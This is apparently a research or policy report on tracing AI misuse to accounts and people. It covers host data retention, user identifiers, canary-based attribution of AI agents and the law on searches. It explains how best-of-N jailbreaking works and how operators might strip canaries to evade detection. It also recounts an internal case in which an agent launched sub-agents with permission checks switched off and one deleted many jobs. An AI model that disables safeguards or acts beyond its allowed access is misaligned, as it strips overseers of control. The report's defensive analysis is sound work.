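Anthropic's pages differ on how long it keeps ordinary API traffic. According to *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company deletes prompts and answers within 30 days. A newer page, *API and data retention*, states that Anthropic does not retain conversation content by default, except for its most capable models. Both can be true, because content deleted at once is also deleted within 30 days. But an investigator can't count on finding the text of a request to an older Claude model, even the next day.

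If a classifier flags a conversation as breaking the rules, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. In the third year, someone could therefore see that a conversation had been flagged but could no longer read it.

Whether a transcript exists, and for how long, can depend more on the product a worker uses than on the host. Apps such as Claude Code run sessions on users' own machines. Anthropic keeps transcripts of these sessions for six years by default if they fall under its Compliance API, which gives organisations access to their own records. A question asked through an employer's Claude Code account may therefore leave a transcript until 2032, while the same question asked through a shared API key may leave none.

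Amazon Bedrock, the cloud service on which Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs models from several developers, produces separate records for the customer and for AWS. The customer can switch on invocation logging, which saves each request and answer with the time, a request ID, the model and the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). AWS delivers these logs to the customer's own storage. Trend Micro, a security company, notes that invocation logging is off by default, so a customer who turns it on only after discovering a theft will have no invocation logs from before then.

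CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, records which AWS identity made a call. It records the use of agents, knowledge bases and guardrails (filters that a customer applies to requests and answers) only if the customer turns on extra settings, which AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* describes.

AWS's staff normally have no access to the text. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists exceptions for particular models, where AWS stores text so that automated systems can check it for abuse. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only what a classifier has flagged. Requests from the same vendor to the same servers can therefore leave quite different evidence, depending on the model.

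For Microsoft and Google, the table covers only Claude models, and Anthropic documents how these are handled. Google sells them in two versions, one managed by Anthropic and one by Google, and the retention rules are those of the company managing the service. An investigator has to find out which version a vendor bought before asking either company for logs.

| Host | Identity on a request | Transcripts and retention | Off unless the customer acts | Who can read the text | End-user identifier |
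|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | API key, tied to a project and organisation | Up to 30 days; none with zero retention | End-user identifiers | OpenAI's reviewers; nobody there with zero retention | Optional |
| Anthropic API | API key, usually tied to a workspace and organisation | Most capable models: 30 days. Others: 30 days at most, perhaps none. Flagged: up to 2 years | End-user profiles | A few approved reviewers, for flagged content | Optional |
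| Amazon Bedrock | AWS identity | AWS: up to 30 days for some models. Customer: as long as it likes | Invocation logging; some CloudTrail events | Customer reads its own logs; automated systems read AWS's | Customer can match request IDs to its own records |
| Claude on Microsoft Foundry | Key or login under an Azure subscription | Anthropic's rules; 30 days for the most capable models | Retention, for subscriptions that had switched to zero retention | Anthropic, under its own rules | Anthropic's retention pages do not specify |
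| Claude on Google Cloud | User or service account, if data-access logs are on | Anthropic's or Google's rules, depending on the version; 30 days for the most capable models | Data-access logs | Anthropic or Google, depending on the version | Anthropic's retention pages do not specify |

### One request from a worker to the model

In this invented example, worker 4127 at a data-labelling firm types a question into the firm's labelling tool at 10:15 one morning. The tool sends it to the firm's server, which forwards it to a Claude Fable model on Amazon Bedrock. The firm has switched on invocation logging.

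| Record | What it contains | Trace of the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling tool | Her login, the task number, the question | Her worker number |
| Firm's server, as the question arrives | Worker 4127, her network address, task, time | Her worker number and address |
| Firm's server, as the request leaves | The firm's AWS identity, time, perhaps the request ID that AWS returns | None, unless the firm saves her number with the request ID |
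| CloudTrail | The firm's AWS identity, the server's network address, time | None |
| Invocation log | Time, request ID, model, token count, question and answer | Only what she wrote |
| AWS's 30-day store | Question and answer | Only what she wrote |

The firm's server replaces her login with the firm's AWS credential, so her identity is lost there. It has to do something like this because she has no AWS account.

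The firm can restore the connection by saving AWS's request ID next to her worker number. If it hasn't, an investigator has to match the two sets of records by time. Suppose the server sends 20 requests a second and its clock may differ from AWS's by two seconds in either direction. That leaves a four-second window containing 80 possible matches. If both sides kept the text, the investigator can usually identify the right request by its wording. If invocation logging was off and AWS's copy has expired, all 80 requests remain possible matches.

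Under a zero-data-retention agreement, the host can lose the worker's network address as well as the text. Anthropic's API refuses requests sent directly from a web browser if the customer has such an agreement, so a customer with a web application must send them through its own server. The host then sees the server's address instead of the worker's.

### End-user identifiers

The firm could also attach a label to each request, identifying to the host the worker who made it. OpenAI calls this a safety identifier and recommends it for products with individual users, but does not require it. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises customers to hash each username or email address before sending it. A hash is a string computed from other text. The same address always gives the same hash, but the hash does not reveal the address. An investigator who knows the firm's method and has its staff list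 can hash all 200 addresses in well under a second and look for the match.

OpenAI uses the label mainly to avoid punishing a whole organisation for one user. If an organisation's requests repeatedly look dangerous, OpenAI sends a warning and, usually after seven days, cuts off the organisation's access to the model. When the requests carry labels, OpenAI can block one label instead, which it currently does for suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. An honest customer with one worker who misuses the model therefore has a good reason to send accurate labels. OpenAI also reminds customers to stop a blocked user from opening a new account, because OpenAI would see the new account as a new person.

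Anthropic's version holds more information. Anthropic's *User Profiles* describes how a customer can create a profile for each of its users, or for a company to which it resells Claude, and put the profile's ID in a request's header. The profile has fields for a name, a country, a hashed email address and the date the user joined, which the customer can fill in or leave blank. Anthropic's *List User Profiles* labels the user's details "not verified by Anthropic". The customer can also delete the whole profile. But Anthropic decides whether to approve a profile for certain programmes, in which the user enrols through a link, so an approved profile may be better evidence than an ordinary one.

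A host cannot check the label because it never deals with the worker and receives the label from the same server that dropped her login. If two colleagues share a login at the firm, the label is wrong in the same way as the firm's own records. Some requests may also lack the label, because OpenAI's labels do not carry over between parts of its API, and a programmer who adds the label in one part can easily forget another.

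A dishonest customer can do much more harm by falsifying the user labels. A reseller with one abusive buyer could attach a new label to each of the buyer's 1,000 requests, and the host would see 1,000 users who had each asked one odd question. The reseller could also label all the requests as coming from another, innocent buyer. Such a reseller is the uncooperative deployer in Ansari's survey. A better label format would not help, because the reseller would still decide what goes into it.

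Labels can also help identify requests from a thief using the firm's key outside its systems. If every genuine request carries one of 200 known labels, a request with a missing or unknown label probably did not pass through the firm's server, which would rule out much of the staff's ordinary work as its source. A careful thief could copy a label, though. Anthropic's documentation shows a customer listing its profiles with an ordinary API key, so a thief whose stolen key had that permission could choose a real user to blame.

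A gateway between the customer and the host adds a step to tracing a user. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many hosts, combines the customer's label into its own hash and sends the host only that hash. The host would have to ask OpenRouter which customer and label the hash stands for, then ask the customer who the label stands for. An account's unlabelled requests all reach the host under a single identity. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a similar service that passes labels to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and it also advises customers not to send anything that identifies the person.

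This protects workers' privacy and is a sensible default, though it leaves the host dependent on the customer's own list of labels and names.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began to require that all prompts and answers for Mythos-class models, its most capable, be kept for 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the rule applies on every platform that offers these models, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's. It mostly affected business customers with zero-retention agreements, since Anthropic already stored consumer conversations. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that the rule overrode those agreements.

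Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models under the rule. Only approved partners can use Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, while Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 are generally available. Each Fable model has the same underlying model as the Mythos model of the same number, but with extra safeguards, particularly for hacking and biology. Older Claude models keep their previous terms.

Anthropic's main reason is that some misuse is visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, somebody sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. If each version independently has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 300 works is about 95%. A filter that discards each request after checking it would stop most of the 300 but miss the pattern, which a reviewer with the whole series would recognise immediately.

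The other reason, which is more closely connected with attribution, is that a thief may use a customer's stolen key to attack the customer itself, including its data, employees and clients. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic says it has seen such attacks and caught several only by looking across many requests over time. Each request arrives with a valid key, but a change in behaviour, such as new subjects or unusual hours, could reveal the thief, and the host needs earlier traffic to notice a change.

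The same commentary describes a case inside Anthropic involving an employee whose AI use was not logged. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster of sensitive machines. The agent started other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. People learned of the deletions from the damage. Anthropic knew which employee had set the task and which machines the agent had touched. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it cannot confirm this because there was no record to consult.

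By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled route, for example after an automated system has flagged it, and a log records each access. Anthropic describes the log as tamper-proof. Anthropic automatically deletes the text after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

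The documents conflict on whether 30 days is the minimum or the maximum retention period. *Covered Models* gives it as "at least 30 days", while AWS's page on abuse detection gives it as "up to 30 days" for Fable 5 and 5.1. An investigator who needs text from Bedrock should assume it is kept for no more than 30 days.

The arrangements with cloud platforms have also changed. At the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, AWS required customers who wanted to use either model to choose the setting "provider_data_share", which instructed AWS to keep their data and share it with the developer. According to Anthropic's current help page, data from Bedrock stays in AWS and data from Google's platform stays in Google's cloud. If a customer's retention is still set to "none", AWS blocks the request and returns an error.

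Keeping each cloud's data in that cloud exposes it to fewer companies, but may make it harder to link one attacker's activity across platforms. An attacker who uses one stolen key on Bedrock and another on Anthropic's own API would leave transcripts in both places. Somebody would have to compare the two sets of transcripts, or at least the warnings each produced, to recognise them as one person's work.

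### The dispute over zero retention

Many customers could not accept the rule. Banks, hospitals and law firms often have legal or contractual duties that restrict who may hold their data, and Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a company that lets a new supplier store its data may have to notify all of its own customers and rewrite contracts. The company may also handle privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports that only specially cleared people may read, so a reviewer at Anthropic should not read them, even if all access is carefully logged.

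On 19 August, OpenAI offered these customers an alternative, Private Safety Processing, which it describes in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The text stays on infrastructure the customer controls, and automated systems look for patterns across related requests. If they find one, OpenAI learns the type and severity of the activity but does not get the text. The customer gets the full alert and can decide whether to share more. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the system with Anthropic's rule.

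About two weeks later, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, including signs of stolen credentials, and send any warnings directly to the customer. Anthropic's employees do not need to review anything. The company planned to phase the system in from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications.

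The 30-day retention rule is still the default, so Willing's headline is wrong to describe the requirement as over. The exemption is temporary and covers only eligible customers' use of the Fable models, and Anthropic can withdraw it. In the meantime, those customers have what they had asked for. Real-time classifiers still run, but Anthropic does not keep 30 days of their transcripts, and the new system meant to replace that retention is not yet in place for them.

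OpenAI also reserved the right to withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe harm. Its staff may then read conversations that a classifier flags. OpenAI has to notify the customer in writing first, which is fair to an honest company but also warns the suspect if they are the person there who receives such notices.

Moving the transcripts to the customer should help when an outsider has stolen a key. The customer's security staff can judge a warning better than a host can, because they know which employees were working at the time and whether a request fits a real project. They can also compare the transcripts with their own login records, which a host would have to request.

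It helps much less when the customer is the problem. A reseller would receive the warnings about its own buyers, and a data-labelling firm that had given everybody the same key would have a reason to hide that. An intruder who controlled the customer's cloud account might also delete the transcripts. Anthropic's announcement does not explain what happens if a customer ignores a warning, or how long the rolling window is. Under its own system, OpenAI would at least know the category and severity and could cut off access, but it would have to ask the suspect's employer for the evidence.

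### Thirty days against three real delays

Anthropic designed the 30-day rule to catch misuse in progress, and the length is reasonable for that purpose. Thirty days of logs would cover nearly all of the month in which the hacktivist GTG-50029 used stolen keys, if somebody noticed as the campaign ended. But attribution often starts much later. The table applies a 30-day limit to three of Anthropic's own cases.

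| Case | Delay before discovery | What a 30-day store would have held | What Anthropic searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors' API key | Several weeks | The last 30 days, including the two weeks or so with Mythos Preview | Its logs of the activity |
| Break-in during a test in April | About three months | Nothing | Saved transcripts of test runs |
| Feedback platforms without classifiers | Eleven months from the start | About 9% of the period | Saved transcripts from the platforms |

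The rule did not cover any of these records. It took effect in June, after Anthropic had closed the contractors' route and restored the classifiers, and the test transcripts were Anthropic's own research records rather than customer traffic. The reviews of the tests and the feedback platforms relied on transcripts that Anthropic stored separately and for much longer than 30 days. How long it kept the logs in the contractors' case is not public.

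In the contractors' case, 30 days of records would have been enough for the most serious part, provided Anthropic froze them at once. Otherwise, the oldest records would keep expiring during the investigation. If a vendor took three weeks to supply its list of project assignments and nobody had copied the transcripts, only those from the last nine days before the discovery would remain. Anthropic's rule exempts material under a safety investigation from deletion, but somebody has to open the investigation and decide which traffic it covers.

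The eleven-month gap would have been nearly impossible to review if only about the last month of logs had remained on the day of discovery. Assuming the 133 million exchanges were spread evenly, about 12 million would have been left, including five or six of the 62 flagged transcripts that staff read in full. Anthropic could still have reported that it had found no clear misuse, but the statement would have covered only that month.

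Longer retention for flagged conversations would not have filled the gap, because the classifiers recorded no flags on the feedback platforms. Flagged text can last for two years, even under a zero-retention agreement, which is long enough to cover all three delays. But this exemption doesn't cover misuse that everybody missed at the time, which can take eleven months to discover.

Even stored transcripts may go unread. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's automated monitors sampled 25% of the more consequential actions in internal use of common coding agents, but 0.2% of other internal API traffic in which a model used tools. If the monitors picked requests independently at the lower rate, someone who made 100 requests would have about an 18% chance of having at least one examined.

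If hosts kept everything for a year, the stored text would be a target for thieves. In the Fireworks breach, an intruder found working credentials in saved records from coding agents and used them to go further. A request log without the text is much safer to keep. It could record the time, key, network address, request ID and a hashed worker label for each exchange. At an assumed 500 bytes per entry, a log of all 133 million exchanges on the feedback platforms would take up about 67 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The log would not reveal what anybody had asked, but an investigator who learned of one suspicious exchange from another source could use the log to find the worker's label and every other request with that label.

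## Marking what an agent reads so that its account can be found

A host's log is useful only if someone knows which of its millions of exchanges to look at. A report from the victim of an AI agent is little help, because the victim has a record only of what the agent did, and the host has a record only of the agent's account and requests. Chocron and colleagues propose connecting the two records by planting distinctive content, which they call a canary, where the agent will read it. If the agent passes the canary to its model, the host can find it in the log, along with the account that sent it.

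They accept that investigators can already trace an agent without canaries by combining platform records, payment trails and court orders. But they object that each case needs its own investigation across several organisations, while a single operator can run many agents at once.

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer builds into a model's answers. It can help show which model wrote a message, but not which account was used, and thousands of accounts may use the same model. To find the account, an investigator has to send a signal through the agent and into the host's log.

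### From the planted text to the account

The protocol begins when an authority prepares a list of canaries that would look natural in the setting and secretly draws some at random. The authority might be a police force, a platform's abuse team or another accountable organisation that acts for victims. It can use an AI model to write the list and to work the chosen canaries into a message, file or web page.

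Next, the authority has to get the agent to read the marked texts. If the agent answers messages, the authority can write to it. Otherwise, the authority must predict where the agent will go next. This is easy if the agent keeps returning to one website, and still possible if it is working through a company's staff list. It is much harder if the agent only follows a general pattern, such as attacking a certain type of organisation.

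The authority also needs to know when the agent read the canary. For a message, this is when it was sent. A planted file can raise an alert when something opens it. Security companies already sell such decoys for use against AI agents, as Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) describes.

The authority then sends the canaries and a narrow time window to the host. It usually doesn't know which host runs the model, so it may have to ask several. Each host searches the sessions active in the window, where a session is the series of calls in one conversation or task. It ranks the sessions that contain enough of the canaries and looks up their accounts. The host can then warn or suspend the account holder, or give the account details to the authority if the law allows. Chocron and colleagues intend the result as a short list for people to review and advise against automatic enforcement.

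Suppose an agent is flooding a shop with false refund claims. At 14:03 the shop's abuse team replies with the case number RMA-7T4Q19. The agent's software adds this reply to the conversation and sends it all to the model a few seconds later. If the model's host searches its logs from 14:00 to 14:10, it finds the number in one session. Agents normally resend the conversation so far with every call, so the number may appear in dozens of requests, and the host needs to find only one of them.

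### Exact strings and properties of the content

The case number is a lexical canary, a string that the host finds by exact matching. If the authority picks its last six characters at random from letters and digits, there are about 2.2 billion possible combinations, so an unrelated session is very unlikely to contain the same number.

Exact strings work badly if the operator uses a program to rewrite incoming text before the hosted model receives it. For such cases, Chocron and colleagues define a semantic canary, a recognisable property of the content such as its style, topic or structure. A person writing to a gym's sales agent might keep adding remarks in brackets, or a web page might combine a countdown clock with warnings that stock is running out. The host needs a classifier to recognise these properties because the wording can change.

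A canary of either kind is "utility-bearing" if the agent would do its task worse without it. For example, an agent exploring a company's network needs filenames to open files. If its operator removed everything that looked like a filename, the canaries would disappear, but the agent could no longer navigate the network.

The authority plants *k* canaries, and the host reports a session as a match if it finds at least *m* of them. A low *m* allows for canaries that the operator has removed or the classifier has missed, but it also lets more innocent sessions match by chance.

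The secret draw is meant to protect the method even if the operator has seen the full list. In one of the paper's examples, the list has 50 canaries, the authority plants 25, and a match requires 18. An operator who removes eight canaries from the list evades the search only if all eight were among the 25 planted. The paper's formula gives about a 0.2% chance of this, although the paper reports 0.38%, probably because of an approximation. The example assumes that the operator removes canaries individually and the rest survive intact. A rewriting program may weaken many canaries at once, so experiments are a better guide to evasion than the formula.

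### A false-match calculation

In the chat experiments, the authority planted 20 semantic canaries and required seven for a match. At one setting, the classifier found a planted canary 91% of the time on average and wrongly reported one in 5% of conversations without it. If the 20 errors were independent, the chance that an unmarked conversation would reach seven would be

P(at least 7 of 20) = Σ C(20, *i*) × 0.05^*i* × 0.95^(20 − *i*), summed from *i* = 7 to 20,

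which is about 0.000034, or one in 29,000. A search of 10,000 unrelated sessions would therefore usually produce no false match.

Chocron and colleagues measured a rate of about 1%, roughly 300 times higher. At that rate, the same search would return about 100 innocent sessions along with the right one. The rate is probably higher because the errors are not independent. Someone who writes formally may also hedge, cite authorities and ask rhetorical questions, which would set off several detectors at once.

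The difference is even larger for forum threads, which contain more text. With each detector set to a 1% error rate, a thread had to match about 13 of the 20 canaries before the false-match rate fell to 1%. Independent errors would produce 13 matches less than once in a billion billion threads. Some detectors may have exceeded their set error rate on these threads, but with a gap this large, many of the errors must have occurred together. A host therefore can't calculate its false-match rate from the error rates of individual detectors and has to measure it on its own traffic, for each set of canaries.

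### Experiments with chats, web pages and hacking tasks

Chocron and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of agent, using their own collections of sessions rather than a host's live logs. The table gives results for semantic canaries. In the rewriting tests, a program paraphrased the content before the agent's model received it.

| Setting | Canaries planted | Needed for a match | Detection without rewriting | Detection after rewriting | False matches |
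|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 20 | 7 | About 100% | Over 97% | About 1% |
| Web pages | 5 | 3 | Nearly 100% | 82% | None in about 7,000 pages |
| Hacking tasks | 5 | 1 | 100% | 100% | Near zero |

For the communication tests, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, generated chats and forum threads for 42 scenarios. Half were malicious, such as scams and harassment, and half were ordinary, such as customer support. Each scenario had 50 conversations, a tenth of which were set aside for testing, giving about 210 base conversations for chats and the same for forums. The 1% false-match rate may therefore come from only a handful of conversations. On forums, the stricter rule of 13 out of 20 lowered the detection rate to about 73%.

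Exact strings worked almost perfectly in chats as long as nobody rewrote the messages. After paraphrasing, only about 20% survived according to the paper's main text, or about 60% according to an appendix. Both figures are surprisingly low, given that the paraphrasing program was told to leave reference codes unchanged. Whichever is right, an authority that expects rewriting shouldn't rely on one exact string.

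The web tests used 10,000 English pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Agents often simplify a page before sending it to a model, and this can remove a canary even if the operator isn't trying to hide anything. Strings in the visible text survived simple clean-up over 98% of the time. When another model, GPT-4o-mini, selected what to keep, a fake book number survived 84.5% of the time and a tracking code 58.8%. Strings hidden in the page's code survived much less often, and some clean-up methods removed certain types every time. An authority that doesn't know how an agent prepares its pages should therefore put the canary in visible text.

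Semantic canaries on web pages produced no false matches in about 7,000 pages, which is much stronger evidence than the chat result. The true rate could still be as high as about 0.04%, or four false matches in a search of 10,000 sessions. The rate per session could be higher than that, because each test page was a single document and a real session may contain dozens of pages, each of which could match falsely.

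A separate small study, *Canary-Based Attribution of AI Agents under Paraphrasing Attacks*, tested choices of *k* and *m* on 200 synthetic chats with a simpler keyword detector. After paraphrasing, the detector identified 47.5% of sessions when it required both of two canaries, 78.5% when it required two of three, and 32% when it required all three. None of these rules produced a false match in 200 unmarked chats. Planting an extra canary therefore helped the authority more than making the rule stricter, at least with this detector and a rewriting program that did not target canaries.

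### What it costs an operator to remove canaries

The hacking tests were the most realistic, because a working agent had to finish a task. Chocron and colleagues built 15 practice websites with security flaws, and the agent had to find a hidden piece of text on each one. The agent ran on Qwen 3.5-9B, another small open-weight model, and made three attempts at each site.

One test put canaries, in this case random identifiers, in places such as filenames and page text, and used a program to try to find and remove them before the agent saw them. With the program running, the agent succeeded in 4 of 45 attempts, down from 23 of 45, and 77% of the canaries in filenames still got through. The operator would therefore have lost most of the agent's usefulness without reliably escaping detection.

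A second test used semantic canaries and a program that paraphrased the pages. The agent's success rate fell from 42% to 31%, a difference of about five successes in 45 attempts, which could easily be chance. Paraphrasing may therefore have barely reduced the agent's success, but it also failed to hide the agent. The host still detected every session when one canary was enough, and over 90% when it required two.

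The paper's central claim is that evasion damages the agent's work. The first hacking test supports this strongly for one weak agent and one aggressive program. A more capable model might be better at separating what the agent needs from what it doesn't, and could perhaps remove more canaries with less damage. Chocron and colleagues used few model families and recommend tests with others. Until somebody runs them with current frontier models, nobody will know how much evasion would damage a skilled operator's work.

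The evidence is much better for careless operators. Someone whose badly configured agent is overwhelming a website has no reason to rewrite what the agent reads, so one random string should be enough to find the account.

### The cost of searching

A search for exact strings takes little computing time. Chocron and colleagues timed searches of 2,000 to 13,000 sessions and found that the time grew in proportion to the number of sessions. Comparing tokens, which a computer stores as whole numbers, was about twice as fast as comparing characters. A host searches only the sessions in the window, so the total size of its logs doesn't matter much. A busy host might have a million sessions in the window, but it can divide them among many machines.

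Semantic canaries require more preparation. The chat classifier read the model's internal state, which has 6,656 numbers for each token. Storing them at two bytes each would take about 133 megabytes for a session of 10,000 tokens, and about 133 terabytes for a million such sessions. Chocron and colleagues suggest a rolling store that covers only the search window. If a victim reported an attack the next day, the data might already be gone, and the host would have to recompute it from the transcripts. The web classifier avoids this problem because it works on the text itself.

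Both classifiers also had to learn their particular canaries in advance. An authority can invent a new list of styles and layouts in minutes, but a host can't search for them in the same way until it has trained a classifier on them. A general-purpose model could probably read and judge each session instead, but this would cost much more per session. For urgent cases, hosts and authorities would probably have to agree on standard lists beforehand, and operators might then learn what was on them.

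### What the method cannot find

The authority can plant a canary only while the agent is still active. If the agent finished its work on Sunday and the victim discovered the intrusion on Monday, the agent may never return to read the canary. Chocron and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't fully tested canaries left where an agent is only expected to go.

The host must also still have the text, and it may not if the customer has zero retention or the report comes late. A host could instead check requests for live canaries as they arrive, much as it runs its classifiers, but then the authority would have to register each canary before the agent read it. The method does not work for an agent that runs entirely on its operator's own machines, because no outside host receives the requests. It can work for an open-weight model if a company such as Fireworks AI hosts it.

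A match proves that a session contained the canary, but not that the session caused the harm. If the authority puts a canary on a public web page that a scraping agent keeps visiting, a student who asks an AI model to summarise the same page will also have the canary in her session. A narrow time window makes such false matches less likely, and a private message or a decoy file that nobody else has reason to open makes them less likely still. The host's reviewers should also check that the session contains the harmful acts the victim reported.

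Finding the right session identifies only an account, which may be shared, stolen or owned by a reseller. If a firm's workers share the key, the host can give the firm the exact time and text of the request to match against its own records. If the key is stolen, the host should warn the key's owner. If the account belongs to a reseller, a warning could prompt it to delete the customer records that the authority needs.

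An attack may also use many accounts, so matches with ten accounts could mean ten operators or one. Chocron and colleagues tested whether they could identify a single session, and left combining several results into a picture of one campaign for later work.

### Using text that was already in the victim's files

Most victims won't have planted marker text before an attack, but their files already contain a lot of distinctive text. A line from an internal log may contain a machine name, a time to the millisecond and a long random identifier that occur together nowhere else. If an agent read that line and sent it to a hosted model, the host could search for it afterwards. The victim's access records might show when the agent read it.

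Chocron and colleagues write that a lexical canary can be a passage taken from the agent's input if it is long enough to be unique within the time window. But their formal definition refers to inserted text, their protocol starts with inserting it, and all their experiments use planted canaries. They therefore did not test how often a search for existing text would succeed.

There is no obvious technical reason why searching for an exact string from the victim's existing files should work less well than searching for a planted canary of the same length, provided the agent sent the text to its model unchanged. The victim would have to choose text that was never public and that the intruder definitely read. In the Hugging Face intrusion, searching for a line from one of the stolen files might have led OpenAI to the responsible test sooner than comparing credentials did.

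The victim's own use of AI could cause false matches. An engineer may have pasted the same log into a model to fix a fault, and investigators often give a model the attacker's traces to analyse. The victim can list the accounts its staff use so that the host can exclude them, but the host should not do this automatically, because the intruder may have been using one of them.

Confidentiality is another difficulty, because a victim that doesn't know which host to ask would have to send pieces of its private files to several. It could reduce the harm by sending something that reveals little, such as a file path with a random identifier, rather than a customer's record.

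US investigators have already used distinctive text to ask an AI company to identify a user. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes an investigation of websites that carried child sexual abuse material. The sites' administrator told an undercover agent about his use of ChatGPT, including particular prompts and the answers he received. The government obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to provide information on the person who had entered the prompts, and OpenAI returned a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet's contents are not public, so it is unclear whether OpenAI found the account by searching for the text.

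Pfefferkorn considers a false match highly unlikely in that case, because the account had to contain both a specific prompt and long, specific answers. An investigator looking for an AI agent would usually have only the text that went into the model, since the answers stay with the operator. A long random identifier, unlike a common phrase, could make up for the missing answers. Agents also tend to use a host's API, where transcripts may be deleted much sooner than a person's saved chats.

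### Who may order a search

Under Chocron and colleagues' proposal, hosts would accept requests only from organisations with proper standing. They would authenticate each request, limit how many an authority could make, keep a record for audit and review the result before identifying anybody. The paper leaves the question of who has standing to policy and law. Its definition of an authority covers both a platform's abuse team and a police force, although they have very different powers.

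After a victim's report, a host could search its own logs, find the session and suspend the account. This would stop the attack without revealing the customer's identity to the victim. A victim who wants to sue, or a police force that wants to make an arrest, needs the host to disclose that identity.

In the United States, OpenAI (2026) requires a subpoena, court order or warrant before it gives the government account details, and a warrant or its equivalent for the text of conversations. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that the Stored Communications Act, a US law that protects electronic messages held by service providers, covers both prompts and answers. If so, the government would need a warrant for the text regardless of company policy.

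OpenAI's policy doesn't fit a canary search well, because a request has to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue" and the search is meant to find that account. OpenAI could treat a unique string and a time window as sufficient identification. That would be much harder to justify for a writing style that matches one conversation in a hundred.

Under the policy, OpenAI also notifies users before disclosing their data, unless the law prohibits it or the circumstances are exceptional. But the canary protocol assumes that the host keeps the request secret from the operator. If the operator is careless, notifying them does little harm and may prompt them to switch the agent off. In a criminal case, the authority would probably want a court order that forbids notice, because an operator who was notified could destroy the agent's own records.

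The nearest legal precedent concerns phone locations. After a 2019 robbery at a Virginia credit union, police used a geofence warrant, which requires a company to hand over data on phones that were in a certain area at a certain time. In *Chatrie v. United States*, the Supreme Court ruled on 29 June 2026 that obtaining such data is a search under the Fourth Amendment, the US Constitution's restriction on searches, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* explains that the Court left lower courts to determine whether the warrant had probable cause and was specific enough.

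Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026) point out that the ruling never mentions AI, but they think it weakens the argument that people give up their privacy by typing into a company's system. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* describes the Fourth Amendment's protection of chatbot conversations as an open question. Like a geofence warrant, a canary search has no suspect and begins with everyone who was active in a period. But because the canary is a random string, the search should return only sessions that received it, whereas a geofence returns people who happened to be nearby.

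This is a good reason to treat the two kinds of canary differently. A program that searches 10,000 sessions for one random string may return a single conversation for a reviewer to read. A search for semantic canaries, at the 1% false-match rate from the chat tests, could return about 100 conversations between innocent people and their AI models, some about illness or legal trouble. A judge could reasonably approve the first search and reject the second, or allow the second only if the host's staff rule out the innocent sessions before the police see anything.

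A judge would also need to know where the authority plans to plant the canary. A government could put one on a protest group's website and ask hosts which accounts had read it. The search would be technically accurate, but everyone it identified might have done nothing except ask an AI model about a protest. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urges AI companies to resist "reverse" warrants, which are used to identify the people connected with a place or search term.

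Hosts may also prevent canary searches by changing what they store. After Google began to comply with geofence warrants, they grew to over a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. Pfefferkorn recounts that Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply. If canary searches became as common, an AI host could similarly delete transcripts sooner, which would also remove evidence that investigators need in other cases.

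## Tying each request to a person

A canary search identifies only an account, so somebody still has to find the person behind it. Several proposals would avoid this step by recording who makes each request at the time. They mostly come from ordinary computer security, where engineers have long worried about copied passwords and edited logs.

### Credentials that work on one device

A firm could replace an API key that works for anyone with a separate token for each worker. Each token would expire within minutes or hours and work only with a secret on that worker's device.

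A user's laptop generates a secret private key, which it uses to sign messages, and a matching public key, which lets others check the signatures but not produce them. When the user logs in, an authorisation server (a server that issues tokens) puts a fingerprint of the public key into the user's token. A thief who copies only the token can't produce the matching signature, so the server that receives the request refuses it.

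Two internet standards describe how to do this within OAuth 2.0, a widely used system for giving programs limited access to accounts. In one, *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, the laptop proves that it has the private key while setting up the encrypted connection. The server compares the laptop's certificate, a file that contains the public key, with the fingerprint in the token and must reject the request if they don't match. This is awkward in web browsers, which tend to interrupt the user to ask her to choose a certificate.

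*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) puts the proof in the request itself. The laptop signs a short statement that contains the request's web address and method, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The server accepts only recent statements and can also reject any statement that reuses a number.

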